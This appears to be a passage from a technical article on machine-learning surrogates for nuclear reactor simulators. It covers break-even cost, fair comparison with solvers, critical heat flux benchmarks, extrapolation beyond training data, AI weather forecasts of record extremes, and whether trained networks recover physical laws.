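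The second substitute uses XGBoost, a method that builds a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It takes the current state and the turbine power for the next ten steps and predicts all 20 variables for those steps. Running it repeatedly produces a full day. Beja-Battais and colleagues scaled the variables from 0 to 1 and measured squared errors of 0.4 for coolant temperature, 1.1 for rod position, 2.7 for iodine, 4.0 for neutron density and 6.2 for xenon. These figures appear to be sums over the day, since an average squared error on that scale would normally stay below 1, so they are useful mainly for ranking the variables. They total 14, with a spread of 26, which means that the errors were far larger on some transients than on others. Xenon and iodine depend on each other, and their errors built up over the day, even though both vary slowly and should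 be easy to predict.

The tree model took about as long to run as the conventional solver, so the denominator of the break-even formula is nearly zero. If the model took 4.5 seconds against the solver's 5, it would need 3,940 uses to make up the time spent on the simulator runs alone, and each later use would save 10%. If it took 5 seconds, it would never make up that time.

Beja-Battais and colleagues suggest using a surrogate to find a nearly optimal plan, from which a trusted solver and optimiser would start. They do not propose that the surrogate choose the control actions by itself.

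### Comparing at equal accuracy

The Framatome calculation compares the network with an IDAS run that takes 5 seconds. But IDAS at that setting is more accurate than the network, and a solver can usually run faster if the user accepts larger errors. If IDAS at a looser setting matched the network's accuracy in half a second, the break-even number, with one hour of training, would rise from 1,115 to about 11,200.

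McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined how often researchers overlook this. They reviewed papers on partial differential equations for fluids, which belong to the same family as the balance equations in a system code. Their search, which ended in April 2023, covered publications since 2016 by 258 authors and the citations of two central papers. Of 358 candidate papers, 82 used machine learning to solve such an equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method.

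Of these 82 papers, 76 reported that machine learning outperformed a standard method. McGreivy and Hakim checked whether the main claim in each of the 76 rested on a comparison at equal accuracy or equal run time, and whether the standard method was an efficient one for that equation. Sixty (79%) failed at least one of these checks, 2 may have failed, and 14 made a fair comparison. When unsure, McGreivy and Hakim gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

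They also repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, mostly choosing highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems in simple shapes. One network for two-dimensional flow, published as 1,000 times faster, was only seven times faster. Another, published as 24 times faster, was ten times slower. The standard method outperformed the network in seven of the ten cases. Standard solvers are at their best on such problems, so these ten cases are not a fair sample of all 76.

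The 79% does not apply directly to plant simulators either, because the review left out flows that mix phases, such as water with steam, ordinary differential equations like Framatome's, and surrogates that predict only summary quantities. The two rules apply everywhere, though, and a published speed-up for a nuclear surrogate means little until its developers have compared the surrogate with the fastest adequate version of the simulator.

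A neural network can still be much faster than a conventional solver when the two are compared at similar accuracy. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) first compared their network for airflow around wing sections with the solver at full accuracy, and later acknowledged that they should have lowered the solver's accuracy to match the network's. After they did so, the network was still 9.5 times faster on an ordinary processor and roughly ten times faster again on a graphics processor. These figures exclude the computation needed to train the network. The solver was also a general-purpose package, and McGreivy and Hakim warn that comparing such packages with a network specialised for one problem favours the network.

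McGreivy describes differing reactions to the review in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*. Stephan Hoyer, whose team at Google Research had independently reached similar conclusions, had moved on to weather and climate, where machine learning looked more promising. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells simulations of this kind, argued that AI might do better on complex industrial problems.

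Studies from 2026 partly support Brandstetter. In *Breakeven complexity*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) computed each network's break-even number against the standard solver that matched its error with the least compute, running both on the same kind of hardware. On simple flows in a periodic box, some networks needed hundreds of thousands of uses to break even. The number fell when the researchers added a spatial dimension, lengthened the rollout or made the flow more turbulent.

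A finer grid can instead increase the number of uses a surrogate needs to break even. In the review's own test on flow through porous ground, a network with 1,000 training examples broke even after about 30,000 uses on a 64 × 64 grid and about 900,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. The amount of training data limited the network's accuracy, so a coarse run of the standard solver, which took little compute, could still match it, while the network needed more compute on the finer grid. A surrogate is therefore a good choice when the simulator is slow because the problem is hard at the accuracy the user needs, but not when it is slow only because somebody chose a very fine grid.

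*Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) compares networks with standard solvers under the conditions most favourable to the networks, leaving out the computing needed to produce training data and train them. On three problems, the networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy, and the standard solvers were faster at high accuracy. For flow through porous ground, the network gained speed because its arithmetic suits modern processors, although it did not do fewer operations. For a flow that changes over time, the network took far fewer time steps. For air flowing past a car, it predicted the pressure on the surface without computing the flow around the car.

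The last two mechanisms should also help a nuclear surrogate, which can advance 15 minutes per step and return ten variables instead of the state of every cell. However, Huang and Stuart say that neglecting the computation needed for training is reasonable only if the trained network generalises well to new cases.

### Three ways to speed up ASTEC

The European ASSAS project, which ran from November 2022 to October 2026 with 14 partners, set out to build a desktop training simulator around ASTEC. Trainees would practise on two accidents, a large pipe break and a loss of all power, each with further equipment failures. ASSAS aimed to run ASTEC more than four times faster by simplifying the inputs, improving the programming and training networks on its database of more than 1,000 ASTEC runs.

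Replacing the whole code with a network offers the largest speed-up, but the network has to learn all the physics at once, from the boiling of the coolant to the spread of radioactive material.

Another option is to replace a single module, such as the one for the steam generators, and leave the rest of ASTEC as it is. The network then exchanges data with the other modules at every ASTEC time step, so its errors can build up as they do in a rollout. The gain also has a ceiling. Let the module take a share $p$ of the total run time, and let the network be $s$ times faster than the module. The run time falls from 1 to $(1-p)+p/s$, so the overall speed-up is

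$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

As $s$ grows without limit, $S$ approaches $1/(1-p)$, so replacing a module that takes half the run time can give at most a twofold gain. A fourfold gain needs $1-p \le 1/4$, so the module must take at least 75% of the run time, even if the network takes no time to run. If the network is only ten times faster than the module, the module must take at least 83% of the run time.

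Developers can raise $p$ by replacing several modules with one network. Herranz, Poubeau and colleagues (2025) report in *Looking ahead to severe accident research* that the project chose what to replace by measuring where ASTEC spends its time, and decided to keep strongly coupled processes together, such as the flow of coolant and the melting of the core. The project had no access to MELCOR's source, so it could only consider replacing the whole code.

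The remaining option keeps ASTEC's equations and uses a network only to supply the solver's first guess at each time step. The better the guess, the fewer corrections the solver needs. Even after a bad guess, the solver still has to satisfy the same equations, so the result keeps the accuracy of the original code. This is valuable in a safety application because nobody has to trust the network's output. Beja-Battais and colleagues propose the same approach for predictive control.

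The speedup is smaller, since the solver must still do at least one correction and everything outside the solver takes as long as before. Generating data and training the network also still take time. *NOWS* (2025), which applies the idea to other equations, calculates the break-even number of solves by dividing the preparation time by the time saved per solve. If a network took 100 hours to prepare and saved 2 hours on each ASTEC run, it would break even after 50 runs. *NOWS* shortens the preparation by training on coarse simulations and using the network on finer ones. Coarse training data are safer here than in an ordinary surrogate because the solver corrects the network's errors.

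### What ordinary engineering achieved

By April 2024, before any surrogate was ready, the project had made ASTEC three times faster. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, published in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, attributes the speedup to an optimised reactor model and improved algorithms. According to Herranz and colleagues, the team described the plant with fewer cells, simplified some physical models, ran parts of the code in parallel and adopted faster algebra routines. ASTEC then ran almost as fast as real time until the vessel failed, and several times faster than real time afterwards.

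The coarser grid made the results more sensitive to numerical noise. The team also assumed that all the molten core drops out as soon as the vessel fails, which let them switch off the models of the core and the cooling system from then on. They judged the loss of accuracy acceptable for a training simulator. But MAAP and MELCOR disagree sharply about how fast molten material leaves the vessel, and a surrogate trained on the simplified ASTEC would reproduce the instantaneous drop.

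After a threefold speedup, a further speedup of only 4/3 is needed to reach fourfold. By the formula above, replacing a module that takes 25% of the remaining run time would be enough if the replacement took almost no time to run. Conventional optimisation therefore removed most of the need for a surrogate in this simulator. It helped much less with emergency response and large uncertainty studies, which need to run far faster than real time.

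It is still uncertain whether machine learning can supply that speed for ASTEC. Herranz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the feasibility of fast surrogates "still needs to be proven". The European nuclear research platform SNETP announced a workshop for that November to present intermediate results. In March 2026, the public deliverables that CORDIS listed for *Artificial intelligence for the Simulation of Severe AccidentS* included a report on modelling strategy but no measured speed or accuracy for a finished surrogate. The project's documented speed-up, which is threefold, came from conventional methods.

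### Gaussian processes and lookup tables

Cheaper kinds of surrogate compete with neural networks too. A Gaussian process predicts from the training examples directly, giving more weight to those that resemble the new case. Its prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\mu(x) = k(x)^{\top}\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} z$$

where $z$ lists the training outputs, $k(x)$ holds the similarity between $x$ and each training input, $K$ holds the similarities among the training inputs, and $\sigma^2$ allows for noise ($I$ is the identity matrix). The method also returns a variance, which grows as $x$ moves away from the training inputs.

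Yao and colleagues chose a Gaussian process for their molten-metal loop partly because neural networks often need larger training sets. One simulator run took 6 to 15 minutes, so 10,000 runs at ten minutes each would have taken 69 days on one computer. They had only four uncertain inputs, and they compressed the temperature and flow histories into five numbers per run, which kept more than 99% of the variation. They then fitted one Gaussian process to each number. With so few inputs and outputs, a neural network would have offered little improvement.

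The method scales badly because $K$ has an entry for every pair of training examples. A thousand runs give a million entries. The 11,000 MAAP runs of Jeong and colleagues contain about three million single steps, so $K$ would have more than nine trillion entries. Approximations exist, but neural networks are better suited to step-by-step forecasting with so much data.

Networks can also be more accurate. *Machine learning-assisted surrogate construction for full-core fuel performance analysis* (2021) compares several methods on calculations of how nuclear fuel rods behave in a reactor. The table gives R² for four of the eight outputs.

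| Method | Gas pressure in the rod | Oxide thickness | Highest fuel temperature | Highest hoop strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.960 | 0.440 | 0.912 | −19.4 |
| Gaussian process | 0.348 | 0.920 | −0.461 | −16.1 |
| XGBoost | 0.469 | 0.786 | 0.335 | −11.1 |
| Three-layer neural network | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.909 | 0.631 |

The network beat the Gaussian process on all eight outputs. But a lookup table, which needs no training, predicted the highest fuel temperature as well as the network did, so an engineer who needed only that temperature would have had no reason to train a network. No method scored above 0.06 on one measure of the chance that the fuel cladding fails.

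### Paying again after a change

The break-even formula assumes that the surrogate stays valid for all $N$ uses, but operators replace pumps, revise emergency procedures and load new fuel, and developers release new versions of the system codes. ASSAS states that its models will be specific to the reactor design and scenarios in the training data. After a relevant change, the old runs no longer match the current plant or code, so only uses before that change count towards break-even.

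This is a small burden for Framatome's core model, because a new set of 394 runs takes about half an hour. In the experiments, the concentration of boron, a neutron absorber dissolved in the coolant, stayed constant. Operators lower that concentration as the fuel burns up, so a version for daily use would probably need runs at many concentrations, and perhaps new runs after each refuelling. Even ten times as many runs would take IDAS less than six hours.

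New runs take much more computing with a severe-accident code. At one day per MELCOR run, 2,000 new runs would take 20 days on 100 processors. If the change came after the surrogate had replaced only 1,500 runs, the surrogate would have used more computing than it saved. A screen that sends some cases back to the simulator reduces the saving per use further.

Engineers can avoid retraining from scratch by using transfer learning, which continues training an existing network on a smaller set of runs from the changed plant. ASSAS planned to test this by adapting a network for the phase after vessel failure from a French-type reactor to the VVER-1000, a Russian design, and to measure the resources needed. If 200 new runs were enough instead of 2,000, the 20 days would shrink to two. The engineers would also need to keep some new simulator runs out of training, because only runs of the changed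 plant can show whether the adapted network is still accurate there.

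## Accuracy inside and outside the training data

The test and training scenarios for the severe-accident surrogates came from the same sampling rules, so the test scores measure interpolation. Engineers also need to know what a network does with a case unlike any in its training data. Nuclear researchers have tested this most thoroughly on a smaller problem, predicting the critical heat flux, the heat flow at which boiling stops cooling a surface well.

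Boiling water cools a fuel rod efficiently up to that limit. Above it, the surface temperature jumps, the metal oxidises faster and the rod may fail. Analysts therefore divide the predicted critical heat flux by the rod's actual heat flux at each point, and require the ratio to stay above 1 with some margin. Predicting too high a limit is dangerous because it can hide an unsafe rod. If the true limit is 2,000 kilowatts per square metre and a model predicts 2,600, a rod giving off 2,100 appears to have a margin of 24% when it is already past the limit.

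Engineers still do not understand critical heat flux well (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*), so codes rely on fits to experimental data. The best-known general fit is the 2006 Groeneveld lookup table. An analyst enters the pressure, the mass flux (the kilograms of coolant passing through each square metre per second) and the quality (roughly, the share of the flow that is steam). The table gives the critical heat flux for a tube 8 millimetres wide, and correction factors adapt it to other shapes.

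A network that predicts critical heat flux replaces this table inside a simulator, which still solves its balance equations. The network learns from measurements, so its test error, unlike that of a MAAP surrogate, shows how far its predictions are from experiment. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) describes such networks inside CTF, a code that calculates the flow in the channels between fuel rods. On 2,458 tube experiments held back from training, a plain network was off by more than 10% in 4.3% of cases, compared with more than 30% of cases for two older formulas.

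### The critical heat flux benchmark

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, set up a task force in 2022 to compare such models on equal terms. The organisers gave every participant the same 24,579 measurements, which the NRC had published and which came from 59 sources over some 60 years. All of them were made in uniformly heated vertical tubes 2 to 16 millimetres wide. Participants trained their models on these data and then predicted 560 further measurements that they had not seen.

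About 310 of the blind points lay within the range of the public data. Another 219 came from tubes wider than 16 millimetres, the widest being 37.5. The remaining 34 had a mass flux above 8,000, and the highest was 18,580, whereas the public data stop at 7,694.

By the August 2024 deadline, 31 institutions had submitted 48 models. The list of submissions contains 32 neural networks, 15 models built from decision trees and one based on Gaussian processes. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise*, summarised the results for an NRC workshop:

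| Test data | Best models against the lookup table | Pattern across models |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Errors 3 to 5 times lower | Tree models generally best |
| Blind points within the public range | Errors 2 to 3 times lower | Good, tree models a little more consistent |
| Blind points, tubes wider than 16 mm | Errors up to 2 times lower | Marked degradation, worst for neural networks |
| Blind points, mass flux above 8,000 | No comparison, because the table stops there | Marked degradation, trees somewhat better |

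The middle column describes the best of 48 models, not a typical one. Within the range of the data, the gain over the table is still real, because the participants could not have tuned their models to the blind points. Most models had more parameters than there were measurements. Larger models were more accurate within the range, but models of all sizes became less accurate outside it.

To look for odd behaviour between data points, the organisers also prepared ten artificial series, each varying one input in even steps with the others fixed, and plotted every model's predictions along them. Most models gave smooth curves with no obvious overfitting. The predicted effects of mass flux and quality were broadly similar across models where measurements exist, but the predicted effect of diameter varied more. Where measurements were missing, the predictions differed widely, even at input values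 inside the nominal range. A few models returned the same value however much the length, pressure or mass flux changed.

Le Corre and colleagues called these conclusions preliminary. The full report is scheduled for the end of 2026, according to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*. A second phase began with a meeting in May 2026 and covers uncertainty estimates, the interpretation of models and transfer to other shapes. Its first part covers ring-shaped channels, with 2,215 measurements, and unevenly heated tubes. Submissions for that part are due by September 2027. The second part covers bundles of fuel rods.

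The task force runs another exercise using time-series measurements from a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. OECD NEA's *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects* describes the data as six months of one-second readings, about 15 million for each signal. Participants have to tell an emergency shutdown from a controlled lowering of the control rods, first with 800 seconds of signals and then with less. They also have to forecast selected signals. Submissions were due in September 2026, and OECD NEA scheduled a draft of the results for December. The exercise covers only shutdowns, but it will test forecasts against a real reactor, which no study of a severe-accident surrogate can do.

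### How a network continues past its last data point

What a model predicts beyond its data depends largely on the functions inside it. Many networks use units that replace negative numbers with zero. With one input and one layer, such a network computes

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; a_j x + b_j)$$

Each term is zero on one side of a hinge, at $x=-b_j/a_j$, and a straight line on the other. With many hinges along a curve, the network can follow it closely. Past the outermost hinge, every term is either zero or a straight line, so their sum is a straight line. More layers and more inputs add hinges, but only a finite number, so the output along any fixed direction eventually becomes a straight line.

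Other networks use saturating units such as the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1 for large positive inputs and at −1 for large negative ones. Far enough outside the training data, every unit has levelled off, so the network returns a constant. A decision tree's output becomes constant as soon as the data end, because the tree sorts each case into a group and returns a value learned from the training cases in that group. A case beyond the edge therefore gets the same value as the cases at the edge.

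The invented curve $y = 10x - x^2$ rises to 25 at $x=5$ and then falls. Heat transfer in boiling has a similar shape. As a surface gets hotter, it gives off more heat up to the critical heat flux, and then less as steam insulates it. Suppose the training data cover $x$ from 0 to 4, just short of the peak, and all three models fit them almost perfectly. At $x=4$ the curve has a value of 24 and a slope of 2. In the table, the first network is assumed to keep that slope outside the data, and the saturating one to level off at 25.

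| $x$ | True value | Piecewise-linear network | Saturating network | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (edge of the data) | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| 8 | 16 | 32 | 25 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 36 | 25 | 24 |

The training data show no sign of the peak, so testing the network on held-back points between 0 and 4 would not detect the problem. At $x=8$ the piecewise-linear network predicts twice the true value. In a real boiling calculation, this error would mean predicting good cooling where the surface is overheating.

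The network's slope past the edge of the data also depends on details that hardly affect the fit. If its last hinge is at $x=3$ and it joins the points at 3 and 4 with a straight line, it misses the true curve by at most 0.25 inside the data. But its slope past the edge is now 3, so it predicts 36 instead of 32 at $x=8$. Two networks with almost the same test score can therefore disagree widely outside the data, as the benchmark models did.

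This may also explain why tree models did better on the wide tubes. A tree that returns its value for a 16-millimetre tube is wrong at 37 millimetres, but its prediction does not keep rising or falling as the tube gets wider. If the true curve had kept rising steeply, a straight line would have been closer.

River forecasters use networks with a built-in ceiling. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps an internal memory that it updates at each time step, which suits rivers because the ground stores water between storms. Each unit passes on an output

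$$h_j = o_j \tanh(c_j), \qquad 0 < o_j < 1$$

where $c_j$ is the memory, which can grow, and $o_j$ controls how much of it the unit releases. So $h_j$ always lies between −1 and 1. The usual last stage adds up these outputs with fixed weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$, which means that the predicted flow can never exceed

$$b + \sum_j |w_j|$$

however much rain falls. Training makes the weights only as large as the recorded floods require, and nothing in the data pushes the ceiling higher.

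The ceiling may still lie well above the largest recorded flood. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports a network that predicted river flow from rainfall at 15-minute steps and extrapolated well to Hurricane Harvey, although its training data consisted mostly of low flows. It was more accurate on heavy rain than GSSHA, a simulator based on physical processes, though the researchers had not tuned either model extensively. The result depended on how they constrained the network's weights during training and which rain gauges they used. A forecaster would have to make both choices before a record storm, without knowing which would work.

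### Gaps inside the range

The benchmark models disagreed in places where every input was within its range. This is hard to avoid with five inputs, because the data leave many combinations untested. Dividing diameter, heated length, pressure, mass flux and quality into ten bands each gives 100,000 combinations. The 24,579 measurements would fill fewer than a quarter of these even if no two fell into the same one. In practice the measurements cluster, because a laboratory usually runs a series of tests on one tube.

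A convex hull gives a stricter check than the separate ranges of each input. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band takes around dots on paper. Le Corre and colleagues calculated the hull of the public data in five dimensions and measured how much each blind point would enlarge it. A point that does not enlarge the hull is interpolation in this sense.

The difference between the two checks becomes large when engineers move a model to a new use. *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) compared the tube data with conditions in bundles of fuel rods, the arrangement in a real reactor, using the values that CTF calculated at the spot where the crisis occurred in each bundle experiment. Every input lay within its range in the tube data in 67% of cases, but only 48.7% of cases lay inside the convex hull for models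 with four inputs, and 35.6% for models that also use the heated length. The team calculated the hull from a subset of the tube data, so the true shares inside it may be somewhat higher.

Even a point inside the hull can be far from any training data. Furlong and colleagues therefore also rescaled the inputs to comparable units and measured the distance from each bundle case to the nearest tube measurement in the training data. For the four-input models, the median distance was 0.692, almost 30 times the 0.024 between neighbouring tube measurements.

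About half of the squared distance came from the diameter. The diameter exceeded the largest tube diameter in 33% of the bundle cases, and these were the only cases outside the ranges. Diameter also means something different in a bundle. For a tube it is the physical width, but a channel between rods has no single width, so CTF calculates an equivalent one from the channel's geometry. A range check can find a diameter that is too large, but not this change in meaning.

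Engineers can measure the effect of a gap in the training data by withholding data from one region. *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019) describes such a test on 1,439 tube measurements. The researchers trained models only on data below a chosen mass flux and tested them on everything above it. A cutoff of 5,000 gave 1,242 training points and 197 test points, while a cutoff of 800 gave 74 and 1,365. They also cite He and Lee, whose networks trained at low pressure could predict high-pressure cases only if the training data included a few high-pressure points. Those points let the network interpolate between sparse data instead of extrapolating far beyond it, so a few expensive experiments in a missing region may be worth more than thousands in a region the network already fits.

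### Moving to another design

Furlong and colleagues then tested how accurately the tube-trained models predict the crisis in rod bundles without retraining. They simulated 4,863 bundle experiments in CTF and applied nine prediction methods to the same calculated flow. The table gives the median error of six methods on held-back tube data and on bundles, and the share of bundle predictions off by more than 25%. The "corrected table" is a network that adjusts the lookup table's prediction.

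| Method | Median error, tubes | Median error, bundles | Bundle errors above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 45.7% |
| W-3, a formula for bundles | – | 24.5% | 49.0% |
| Plain network, 4 inputs | 7.6% | 20.2% | 38.7% |
| Corrected table, 4 inputs | 6.9% | 15.5% | 29.1% |
| Plain network, with heated length | 5.4% | 18.3% | 32.0% |
| Corrected table, with heated length | 5.1% | 21.8% | 43.2% |

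The networks did better on bundles than the distances suggest. All four in the table beat both the lookup table and W-3, which engineers had developed for bundles. But their median errors were 2.2 to 4.3 times as large as on tubes, and the most accurate model on tubes had only the fifth-lowest median error of the nine on bundles, so an engineer who chose a model by its tube score would have chosen badly. Including heated length as an input improved all the models on tubes. Le Corre and colleagues had warned that heated length correlates with the critical heat flux in the tube data without causing it, and on bundles it made the plain network more accurate but the corrected table less accurate.

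All nine methods tended to underpredict critical heat flux, which is the safe direction. The corrected table with four inputs was the least biased, so its errors were the most evenly split between too low and too high. The errors in the bundle columns also include errors from CTF. In one bundle, changing only an assumption about how coolant mixes between neighbouring channels shifted the ratio of critical to actual heat flux by more than 45%.

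The evidence on uneven heating is mixed. Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data*, found that a network trained only on uniformly heated tubes did well on those but failed when the heating varied along the channel. In the bundle study, most of the networks were at least as accurate with uneven heating as with even heating. This may be because CTF had already used the actual heating pattern to calculate the coolant's condition at each height, so the networks did not have to account for the pattern themselves.

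Retraining on a little data from the new design should help, but the result depends on the method. Transfer learning, which ASSAS planned to use for the VVER, starts from the old network's weights. If the two designs differ too much, these can be a worse starting point than random weights, a problem called negative transfer. *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains* (Furlong, Salko and colleagues, 2025) compares the options on an artificial problem in which both the inputs and the underlying formula changed slightly. With 75 training points from the new problem, a network trained from scratch had a mean error of 9.6%, and one that reused the old weights had 9.2%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. Adding a stage that trained the network to represent old and new cases in the same way reduced the error to 6.7%. With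 500 points, the three errors were 4.0%, 3.5% and 2.8%.

The same team then applied the method to narrow rectangular channels, a shape found in research reactors with plate-type fuel. In these 400 experiments, the equivalent diameter, length, pressure, mass flux and inlet temperature all stayed within the ranges of the tube data. A check on the input ranges would therefore not have flagged any of the cases, even though the channels were heated from two flat sides and the tubes from all around.

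An unbuilt reactor has no measurements to use for such retraining. Reports in August 2026 that AI predicts fault scenarios for unbuilt reactors go back to a press release in which GSE Solutions, an American maker of training simulators, and Nuclearn, an AI company, announced a collaboration. Nuclearn plans to build several tools that draw on GSE's simulators, including one to support the technical evaluation of new designs such as small modular reactors. The release contains no test, accuracy figure or fault scenario for any reactor. A tool for evaluating a new design would have to learn from a simulator of that design, and nobody could measure the simulator's error on the whole plant until the plant was running.

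### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting offers far more evidence about events beyond the record, because records are broken somewhere every day and thermometers measure the outcome. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather and now beat physics-based forecasts on many average scores. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this holds for unprecedented events. According to Physics World, the team collected records from 2018 and 2020, including 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records from 2020 alone. They compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

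HRES forecast record-breaking events more accurately than the AI models, which predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, particularly for heat. Zhang told the University of Geneva that the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" set by their training period, 1979 to 2017. Zhang and colleagues report mixed results from earlier case studies. AI models did well on the tracks of tropical cyclones and the 2021 North American winter storm, but failed on cyclone intensity and the Pacific Northwest heatwave of the same year.

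Wessel, Spuler and colleagues disputed the explanation in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026). The AI models in these comparisons give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose that on Monday there is an 80% chance of 36 °C on Thursday and a 20% chance of 42 °C. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is 37.2 °C, which is 4.8 degrees too low if 42 °C occurs. HRES is one run of a physics model, so it forecasts a temperature near 36 °C or near 42 °C and sometimes gets the record right. Scoring only the days on which a record fell also favours forecasts that tend to be too hot, because their false alarms on other days don't count.

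Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts that give many possible outcomes. They tested two AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's ensemble, which runs the physics model many times from slightly different starting points. They also included a version of the ensemble with statistical corrections, as weather services use in practice. The test covered heat over land in 2022. A temperature counted as a record if it was above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

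| Record heat in 2022 | Physics ensemble | Corrected physics ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the set | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed for each record forecast, 3 days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |

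The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The AI systems had better Brier scores than even the corrected physics ensemble. The last row shows that the AI systems forecast about the right number of records, whereas the raw ensemble forecast too few and the corrected one too many.

For heat, the muted forecasts that Zhang and colleagues found seem to come largely from asking a network for a single number, rather than from a limit on what it can predict. The result covers only one year and doesn't cover cold or wind. A local record is also a mild form of extrapolation. Before July 2022, 40 °C was unprecedented in London but ordinary in much of the world, so a network trained on global data had learned from places where it is common. A reactor surrogate has no comparable set of similar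 cases in which the core melted.

Jeong and colleagues also trained their severe-accident surrogate on squared error, and it underpredicted escalating variables on most steps. Averaging may be part of the reason, because the ten control-room readings do not fully determine what happens next. Suppose the same readings are equally likely to lead to a peak core-exit temperature of 900 K or 1,700 K. Squared-error training would push the network to predict the mean, 1,300 K, which is below the 1,477 K threshold in their temperature check, even though the chance of crossing it is one in two. More training runs of the same kind would not remove that error, but a network that predicted several possible outcomes could include both temperatures.

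## Whether the network has learned the physics

A common objection to neural surrogates is that they do not model the underlying physics. Good test scores cannot rule this out, because a network can make accurate predictions without modelling the physics. The objection also combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The claim about laws is that the network does not contain the governing law in a form that anyone could use again. Take a tank with floor area $A$ and water level $h$. The level obeys

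$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{Q_{in} - Q_{out}}{A}$$

where $Q_{in}$ and $Q_{out}$ are the volumes of water flowing in and out each second. A network trained on records from one tank may predict its level to the millimetre. An engineer who has the equation can also predict the level in a tank twice as wide, or work back from a falling level to the size of a leak. The network gives no reliable answer to either question if the records cover one width and no leaks.

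The network's outputs need not conserve mass. Suppose two connected tanks hold 60 and 40 tonnes of water and nothing enters or leaves. A network predicts 60.4 and 40.3 tonnes for the next step. Both predictions are within 1% of the true values, but their total is 0.7 tonnes too high. If the same error recurred at each of the 279 steps of a three-day rollout, the surplus would reach 195 tonnes in a system that holds 100.

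The claim about interventions is that the network may answer wrongly when someone changes one thing that never changed alone in the data. Suppose a pump and a valve on the same pipe always acted together in the training data. The flow was 50 kilograms per second when the pump ran and the valve was open, and zero when the pump was off and the valve shut. Let $p$ and $v$ be 1 for "running" and "open" and 0 otherwise. All four formulas below fit the data perfectly:

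| Formula for the flow | Pump on, valve shut | Pump off, valve open |
|---|---|---|
| $50\,p$ | 50 | 0 |
| $50\,v$ | 0 | 50 |
| $25\,p + 25\,v$ | 25 | 25 |
| $50\,p\,v$ (correct) | 0 | 0 |

More data of the same kind would not distinguish between the formulas. A linear model trained from zero weights would learn the third one, because the two inputs are identical in the data and their weights therefore receive identical corrections. It would then predict a flow of 25 kilograms per second through a closed valve.

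### The governing law

Planetary motion is a good test case because its law is simple and known. In the 17th century Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, distance $r$ and a constant $G$. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also contain Newton's law. They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a Transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems held back from training, its R² was above 0.9999.

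They then trained the network further to predict the force. For our solar system they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They next trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula. One was a cosine of a cosine of a single mass and did not include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, velocities and positions as inputs, so the failure was not due to the data or the search.

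Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of Othello games to predict the next move, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. The networks had kept roughly as much information about the board as predicting the next move required. This hints at what plant surrogates retain, because their training is similar and penalises only errors in the next readings. It does not favour an accurate internal account of, say, how much of the core has melted, beyond what is needed to predict those readings.

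The orbit result depends partly on how Vafa and colleagues encoded the coordinates. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the trained network had only partly recovered the order of the bins, which makes distances, and hence forces, hard to compute. They trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates instead. At first these networks' rollouts diverged, with the planet often falling into the sun or flying off to infinity. Adding random noise to the training inputs, as Bae and colleagues did with their reactor surrogate, largely fixed this.

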